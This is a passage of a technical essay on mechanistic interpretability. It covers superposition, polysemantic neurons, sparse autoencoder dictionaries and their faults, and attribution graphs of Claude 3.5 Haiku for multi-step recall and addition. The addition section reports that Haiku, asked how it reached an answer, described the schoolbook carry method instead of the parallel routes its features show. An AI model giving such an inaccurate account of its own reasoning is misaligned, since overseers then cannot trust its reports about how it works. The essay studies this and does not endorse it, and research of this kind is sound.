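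Superposition might also explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. An attacker could change many overlapping features slightly at once so that their interference adds up. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues report that when Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes, its feature directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. Results for deep networks conflict. Gorton and Lewis found that a sparse autoencoder reconstructed robust models better and took this as a sign that they have less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features differently and found that superposition can increase as a model becomes more robust.

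Computing with overlapping features is harder to demonstrate than storing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, in theory, a layer can store exponentially many features and give simple access to them, provided that few are active at once. The known limits on computation are much tighter. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that a network with a fixed number of layers can compute at most roughly m²/log m simple logical functions if it must be able to compute any selection from a family of them.

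A dispute in 2025 and 2026 shows how easily one can misjudge whether a network is computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it beat a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. They concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the design had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also removed the mixing, but changed the training objective to penalize large errors more heavily. Features did share neurons in their network, with each feature using five to seven of the 50. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the output changed to the second feature in every pair they tested. The claim therefore holds,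 but only for a different training objective from the original one.

### Other reasons why neurons respond to several things

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network can spread features across neurons while keeping their directions at right angles. For example, two features can lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) without interfering, although both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis. Researchers would still be right to look for directions, but the network would not be representing more features than it has neurons.

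Polysemantic neurons may also arise by chance. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, the random weights at the start of training can put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. If this happens often in real networks, many polysemantic neurons result from initialization and training rather than a shortage of neurons, and making a network wider would not necessarily separate their features.

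Mixing may also have a use other than storage. Neuroscientists call a related phenomenon mixed selectivity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that neurons that respond to combinations of task variables make it easier for later cells to tell situations apart. The combination itself is useful in such cases, and a researcher who splits a neuron's response into separate features may miss it. This possibility is the most awkward for localization, because the other explanations all leave separate features to find.

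Some apparent polysemanticity comes from how it is measured. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. By this standard, over 60% of the salient neurons in GPT-2 overlapped between positive and negative film reviews, but these two classes are related. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another source of confusion, which is words with several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank".

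Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction have something recognizable in common about as often as those that most strongly activate a neuron. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a part of the network.

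### Days of the week

Even if features overlap as the superposition hypothesis claims, some may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

A circle suits arithmetic with days of the week. If day k, counted from 0 to 6, lies at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), then adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. Neither coordinate identifies the day on its own. The first, for example, is the same for days 1 and 6. Studying each direction separately would therefore give two parts with no clear meaning, because the meaningful feature is the plane that contains both. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such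 circles to add days and months. They revised the superposition hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that models represent weekdays as a circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that the representation of time is continuous, so points between two days should be meaningful. The newer paper took tens of thousands of natural passages that end in a weekday and replaced only the final word with each of the seven days. This tests whether an activation between two days has moved around the ring or merely shifted because of its context.

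If each day has its own direction, like a spoke in a wheel, the days may be closer to ordinary superposition than to a new kind of feature. Usually only one day is relevant at a time, and features that never occur together can share a small space with little interference. That wouldn't explain why the days lie in calendar order, but correlations might. In their survey, Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues (2026) obtained circular arrangements in toy models just by correlating the features. They also cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curved surfaces, so weekdays are not an isolated case.

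This revision changes localization only modestly, because a plane that represents the day of the week is still one part with one task. But the definition of a part risks becoming too loose. If a part can be a neuron, a direction, a plane or a curved surface, it is hard to say what result would show that a network has no such parts.

### Did the hypothesis take risks?

A critic could argue that the superposition hypothesis mainly protected the search for parts from contrary evidence. Researchers expected to find units with one task each, found neurons with several, and concluded that the real units were hidden. If a direction turns out to have two meanings, they can suppose that it contains two features that a finer search will separate. If a feature needs two dimensions, they can change the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition as an open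 question, so they had no agreed way to show that a real model lacked it.

A defender of superposition can reply that the idea came from the study of word embeddings and the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, and wasn't invented to rescue neurons. It could also have failed early, because Elhage and colleagues would have dismissed it if small networks had been unable to store more features than dimensions. It also makes testable predictions. Rarer features should be more mixed, which researchers could check in any network whose features are known. Mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some of their neurons for each input, should have less superposition because adding neurons to them requires less computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this second prediction four years after Elhage and colleagues made it.

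The defender is right about the toy models, where the superposition hypothesis's precise predictions held up. The critic has the better case on large models, because most of the supporting evidence there either is what the hypothesis set out to explain or depends on assumptions about what the features are. The hypothesis's boldest practical claim was that researchers searching a real model's activations would find many more directions with a single meaning than there are neurons. If they had found none, the result would have been ambiguous, because they could have blamed the method, as the fermentation chemists did with methylglyoxal. Finding them would at least show that directions were more than a way to explain why neurons had failed as units of analysis.

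## Sparse autoencoder features as new parts

In 2023 two groups reported finding many such directions in language models. Both used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, hoped to recover the features that the network itself uses. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description.

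Their caution was sensible, because training an autoencoder rewards dictionaries in which few entries are active at a time, so the entries will look somewhat specialized whatever the network does. Anyone judging whether researchers found the network's parts this way has to take that reward into account.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

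fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these numbers:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction for entry i and has length 1. Training adjusts the weights w, the constants b and c and the directions d to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active entry. The researchers set the penalty's weight, λ.

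The reconstruction term and the sparsity penalty together favour dictionaries that describe most activations well with only a few entries. The penalty alone would switch every entry off, while reconstruction alone would hardly constrain the parts. A dictionary with as many entries as there are neurons can rebuild the activations perfectly by giving each neuron its own entry, which would leave researchers with neurons as their parts again.

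Suppose two neurons often have activations 3 and 4 at the same time. With one entry per neuron, the penalty is 7λ. A single entry along the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activations equally well with a value of 5, so the penalty is only 5λ. If the pattern is common enough to justify an entry, training will favour this direction over the separate neurons. Researchers want this result if the pattern is one feature spread over two neurons. But if the neurons represent two separate features that often occur together, the penalties are the same and favour merging them.

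The penalty also makes the entries too small. If a feature's true strength is v and its entry is f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = v − λ/2. Features weaker than λ/2 get an entry of zero.

Bricken and colleagues also relied partly on their own judgment. They looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality but found none satisfactory, so they partly judged dictionaries by whether the entries seemed interpretable. They avoided stronger dictionary learning methods because these might extract features that the network itself cannot read. An autoencoder's encoder is less likely to do this because it is only about as powerful as a layer of the network.

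### Features in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train language models without polysemantic neurons, and concluded that this would not work. Neurons had several meanings even when only one could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explained this with a small example. Four situations are equally likely, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two situations, and so has two meanings, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

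They therefore took an ordinary transformer with one layer and 512 neurons and looked for features in it after training. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 entries never fired on 100 million tokens and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from further analysis.

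One entry they examined in detail responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fires, a share that rises to 98% when the entry fires strongly and falls to 25% when it barely fires. No single neuron behaves like this. Twenty-seven neurons contribute noticeably to the entry's direction, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to the entry's responds to various non-English languages.

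The autoencoder receives no information about what the model does with its activations, so an entry's effect on the model's output is an independent check, and better evidence than a list of examples that activate the entry. When the researchers removed the Arabic entry's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced various entries to fire, the model produced text that matched their descriptions of those entries.

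Arabic script is unusually easy to check, and the researchers admitted choosing such features for that reason. To judge more typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest responses. He based each score on how confident and specific his explanation was, and on whether it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

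The gap is large, but one person did the scoring, and he had helped to develop the method. Despite the blinding, he may have been able to tell which units were features, since a set of examples with a clear theme suggests a feature. The difference was smaller in an automated test, in which a language model received a description of each unit and had to pick out the tokens that the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

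The features might still reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the network had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the trained network's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the scrambled network. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. These features were much poorer than the originals even though the loss was the same, which is the researchers' best evidence that the originals were more than a product of the sparsity penalty.

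### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A one-layer model learns very little, so these results did not show that the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

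The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. It also responds to the bridge's name in other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as "a specific combination of neurons".

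This is direct localization of a concept. It closely resembles the claim about the sentiment neuron, which also tied one property to one part and used steering as the evidence. Here the part is a direction instead of a unit, and its task is much narrower. Steering is still weak evidence that the model relies on the part in ordinary use, especially at ten times the maximum observed activation. The experiment does show that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its label, which Templeton and colleagues had chosen only from what activates the feature.

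*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to the label "Golden Gate Bridge" because the feature usually activates on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. It activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. In the discussion below the critique, one contributor suggests ignoring any activation below about half the maximum. Another points out that a feature may combine two things, such as the bridge and a positive tone, in which case a label based on its strongest activations would not explain its weaker ones.

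*Scaling Monosemanticity* replies that large activations affect the output most, and that setting very small ones to zero makes entries more specific without much loss in reconstruction. This answers the objection for a single entry, but less fully for an explanation that adds up hundreds of entries, since many small contributions can matter together, as they may in the curve circuit. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure the opposite error, in which an entry stays inactive when its concept is present.

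The evidence is stronger for a feature that responds to errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other faults. Raising its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting its activation far below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. The researchers suspected that many other features represent other kinds of errors.

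They also looked for entries that take part in intermediate steps. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model had to choose between "sad" and "happy". The two entries that contributed most to "sad" were one for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, active on "John feels". The researchers confirmed their importance by setting them to zero. These entries have different subtasks, much as the attention heads did in the indirect-object circuit. For these new parts, researchers began complex localization before direct localization had failed.

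### InceptionV1 divided a second time

Unlike language models, InceptionV1 had well-understood neurons to compare sparse autoencoder features with. Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers in which Olah and colleagues had traced the curve circuit. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, which had held up under months of testing. Others were new detectors that filled gaps between the known orientations.

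Other neurons split into several features. A neuron in layer 3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. A neuron in an earlier layer that Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge filters. The second division therefore kept some neurons as parts and divided others, as one would expect if some neurons are single features and others are mixtures.

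Neuron 359 in layer 3b is a harder case. It responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Olah and colleagues had suspected it was polysemantic. Gorton's autoencoder gave it three main entries, one for each orientation and one for both together. She suspected the combined entry was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the combined entry weakened and the single-orientation entries strengthened.

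This fits her suspicion, but it would also fit the opposite view. Describing a curve with a shared entry and a specific one incurs a larger penalty than using one specific entry, so raising λ pushes out shared entries regardless of how the network uses them. Raising λ until the unwanted part fades therefore cannot show that the network lacks it. That would require knowing whether later layers treat the two orientations alike when neuron 359 fires. The hand-built curve circuit had been an independent check of this kind.

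Gorton also found that some features are spread across the branches of InceptionV1's later layers, which process patches of different sizes. She had missed them at first because she trained on one branch at a time to save computing, expecting each feature to lie within the most suitable branch. When she trained on all of layer 3b together, no entry lay wholly on the branch where the curve neurons are concentrated. The most specialized had about 80% of its positive weight there, and many others were spread across branches. She called the work a very early report, and most of its evidence consists of examples. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later reported features spread across layers as well, and left an account of the whole network to future work.

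### Splitting and absorption

Bigger autoencoder dictionaries find new entries, but they also divide entries that smaller ones had found. Templeton and colleagues' two larger dictionaries had entries for earthquakes that the smallest lacked. An entry for San Francisco in the 1-million-entry dictionary became two in the next size and eleven in the largest. This splitting is unexpected if autoencoders recover a network's own parts, because a bigger dictionary should then find more parts and leave the earlier ones alone.

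Bricken and colleagues had studied such a split in detail for base64, a way of writing any computer data in letters, digits and a few other symbols. Their dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits, which makes sense because in this model's tokens a digit is never followed by a separate token for another digit. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found that they contained ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, so the split taught the researchers something about the model, and it would be unfair to treat all splitting as an error.

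It is hard to know how large a dictionary should be. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Features also don't form a neat tree, because those in a small dictionary both split and merge as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal, finer set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarize it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, but also that an unlimited dictionary could give each data point its own entry. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every data point without explaining any of them.

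The size of the dictionary also determines which concepts get an entry. Templeton and colleagues examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept was likely to have its own entry if it made up at least roughly one in N words of the text, where N is the number of entries that ever fire. A concept that occurs once in a billion words would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion entries that fire. Their largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which only about 12 million ever fired. It contained entries for about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

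Absorption is a subtler fault, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of an entry that fires on every word beginning with "e" except "elephant", because the entry for elephants also represents the initial letter. The earlier arithmetic explains why this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "elephant" has strength 3 along a direction for the initial letter and 4 along a perpendicular direction for the animal. The penalty is 7λ with two separate entries and 5λ with one entry that covers both. Since every "elephant" begins with "e", the dictionary needs no extra entry to get the lower penalty.

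The resulting entry's label is right nearly every time the entry fires, but the entry stays silent in some cases the label covers. A researcher who looks only at examples that activate the entry will not notice these misses. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar with Arabic script, where the main entry failed to fire on the prefix "al-" and another entry fired instead. In a circuit, this could make a single rule look like a general rule with exceptions, even though the autoencoder introduced the exceptions.

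### Different dictionaries for one network

Different researchers who examine the same system should find the same parts. Bricken and colleagues made a related comparison by training a second transformer from a different random start and learning a dictionary of features for each. They matched every feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it best. The Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91. The median was 0.72 for all features and 0.46 for neurons, so features carried over between the two networks considerably better than neurons did.

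Half of the entries nevertheless had no match better than 0.72. The researchers suggested that the dictionaries had split features differently or that the networks had learned different ones. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose removed the second possibility by keeping the network fixed. They reported that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts learned sets of features that only partly overlapped. Leask and colleagues reported the same year that larger dictionaries do not converge on a canonical set of features, one that every good dictionary would contain.

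A defender can argue that dictionaries differ because each is a small sample from a much larger stock of real features. The missing London boroughs make this plausible, as does Templeton and colleagues' estimate that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. But agreement should then improve as dictionaries grow, and Leask and colleagues' result counts against that. Sampling also does not explain absorption, where a dictionary contains a slightly wrong version of a feature.

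Dictionaries depend on their training text too. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues on chat models that refuse harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly had no good entry for refusal, while those trained on conversations did. The model was the same in both cases, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

### Missing information and practical tests

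An explanation in terms of dictionary entries covers only what the dictionary reconstructs. In the one-layer transformer, replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Larger models lose more. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the remainder from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. Some researchers add the remainder back as an error term, which restores the model's behaviour but puts everything unexplained into that term.

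If a dictionary contains the model's concepts, its entries should help to detect or change them. Sometimes they do: in work that Sharkey and colleagues describe, one entry tracked whether English sentences were acceptable more accurately than the official labels of a standard test set. More often, no small group of entries matches the concept that a user needs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported weak results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, simpler methods outperformed them.

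Templeton and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a few case studies. They compared entries with directions computed from the same handful of examples, and the directions were usually hard to interpret and poor at steering. They warned that this might hold only when examples are few. An autoencoder may therefore be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for than to someone with a well-defined concept and plenty of labelled data.

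Poor practical results are evidence that a dictionary is incomplete or divides things awkwardly for the task, but they do not show that its other entries are unreal. A biologist's list of cell types could be accurate and still be little help in identifying which patients have a fever.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the encoder to separate the decision whether an entry fires from the estimate of how strongly it fires, which reduces the systematic underestimate of that strength. Wright and Sharkey addressed the same fault with further training. Braun and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error with other measures. These changes address specific distortions but leave open how many parts a network has. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest overall description, which could in principle give a reason to stop splitting features. But Bricken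 and colleagues had earlier tried a similar measure and found that it generally did not track how interpretable the features seemed.

In 2026, scholars still disagreed about whether these features are parts of the model. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, presents both the curve circuit and Bricken and colleagues' features as successful uses of decomposition and localization. *Structuring Sparsity* treats both curve neurons and autoencoder features as cuts through something continuous. Rabiza also describes the number of features as a knob that sets the resolution at which one views the model. That is a reasonable way to use a dictionary of features, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dictionary lists the model's parts.

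### Whether the parts were found or selected

Sparsity ensures that each dictionary entry fires rarely, but not that the inputs activating it have anything in common, as the scrambled network showed. It also doesn't make an entry's effect on the output match what activates it, or explain why a dictionary trained on text responded to pictures of the right bridge. In these respects, the autoencoder picked up something that the network had learned and uses.

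The training objective selects the boundaries between the parts from among many that would describe the activations about as well. Whether San Francisco is one part or eleven depends on the size of the dictionary, and whether a double curve is a part depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty can also give the word "elephant" its own entry while weakening a more general one, and training from a different random start can produce a different list. So localization succeeded in a limited sense. Researchers can often say correctly what a direction responds to and what it does, but they cannot say that it is one of the units into which the network divides its work.

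Sparse autoencoder features fall between a neuron and zymase. The autoencoder learns the directions before anyone labels them, so nobody chooses them for their meanings. Explaining a model's behavior with these features is therefore less circular than explaining it with a direction that a researcher picked because it tracks sentiment. But unlike a neuron, a feature does not exist independently of the procedure that identified it, so researchers always have to ask whether another reasonable procedure would have identified it too.

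The restoration reading describes much of this history well. Once researchers treated directions as parts, they could again make simple claims such as "this feature is the Golden Gate Bridge", but those claims soon had their own problems. The curve neurons are an exception, because the new dictionary kept them. The entries in the John example also show that researchers were moving towards explanations with several parts while they still disagreed about what the parts were.

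Even a better dictionary would not explain how the network turns one set of activations into the next. Researchers could try to read those operations from the weights between features, or they could train transcoders, which are substitutes for the layers.

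## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so its features show what a network represents at one point but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can substitute for the MLP's neurons. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers that use transcoders to trace how a language model reaches a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

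### Replacing the MLPs

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP, and its features contribute only to that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the features there have activations

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),

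where Eₗ is the layer's encoder. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The prediction for the MLP at layer l adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ.

Each matrix D turns the features of one layer into part of another layer's output. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

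The cross-layer design shortens explanations. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, probably because the values in the residual stream grow and the information would otherwise become too small in comparison. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer.

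Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model, in which attention still works as usual. With the research model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The original completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score.

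The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to how the original reached any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt they studied. They added back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also froze the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

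The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers corrected every discrepancy, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Testing whether the mechanisms agree requires making the same change to both models and checking whether they respond alike.

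### From features to a graph

Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between features linear. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. If a source feature s has activation aₛ, and w is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to a target t, the contribution is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w.

For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, it contributes 2 to that feature. All the contributions to a feature add up to exactly the value its threshold is applied to.

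An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens, and its edges are the contributions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't explain where the errors come from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to one. If A is the resulting table of edges, A² gives the influence that nodes have on one another through paths of two steps, A³ through paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence is

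B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The researchers keep only the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated these features as a unit because they affected the same later features and only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a clustering technique that reduces the manual work.

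### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it gives a 98% probability. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for "Austin" and grouped its main features.

Some groups correspond to words in the prompt: "capital", "state" and "Dallas". Another, labelled "Texas", contains features for Texan subjects not specific to a city, such as the state's law and government. The remaining groups are best described by what they make the model more likely to write. The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals in general. The "say Austin" group includes a feature that fires on landmarks in central Texas but most strongly promotes the word "Austin".

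The graph connects these groups as follows:

1. The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state".
2. In parallel, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.
4. A direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin" bypasses Texas.

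The graph contains both the two-step route and the shortcut. To test whether Haiku itself uses the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activations.

Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer named a capital.

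They then tested the middle step more directly. They ran similar prompts about other places, found the features that corresponded to "Texas", and put them in its place in the Dallas prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
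| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The experiment changed only the supposed intermediate step, the state, and left Dallas in the prompt. If the model had only a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, this change should not have produced the new state's capital. The result is good evidence that something in Haiku represents the state and that later layers use it to find the capital.

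The experiment does not show how much the two-step route contributes when the model runs without intervention. The researchers pushed the "Texas" features well below zero and made the substitutes stronger than normal, which may have been enough to override the shortcut. Places outside the United States needed the strongest intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a circuit for states. Factual editing had a similar problem, since an edit could succeed at layers that the trace had not singled out.

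Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The researchers compute the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there, with attention patterns frozen throughout. Before the chosen layer, one feature's direct effect on another must match the graph because both come from the same arithmetic. The indirect effects and the model's answer can fail to match, so the capitals in the table are more informative than the changes in neighbouring features. Lindsey and colleagues also consider the answers the most important evidence. They fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, which left less room to adjust the explanation afterwards.

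### Addition by parallel routes

Ameisen and colleagues also examined how Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". Addition suits the method because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record which ones activate each feature. With ordinary text, they have to guess what a feature does from a sample of passages.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and finding its last digit through separate routes. In the first route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the rough size and the last digit give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it instead described the method children learn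 at school, working from right to left and carrying the one.

The features for combinations, such as "6 + 9", work like entries in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers a and b directly receives an input of the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,

which implies that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

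If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't produce a feature that fires for every pair that sums to 5 and no other pair. The network can build one in two steps, by first detecting particular pairs and then combining those with the same sum.

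The interventions mostly confirmed that the routes are separate. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit route and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size disturbed the estimate but not the last digit.

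This is a double dissociation of the kind neuropsychologists look for. Bechtel's caution about such patterns still applies, but the researchers also have the connections that the graph predicts, which neuropsychologists usually lack. Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar collection of rough rules for arithmetic in the neurons of language models, which supports the result.

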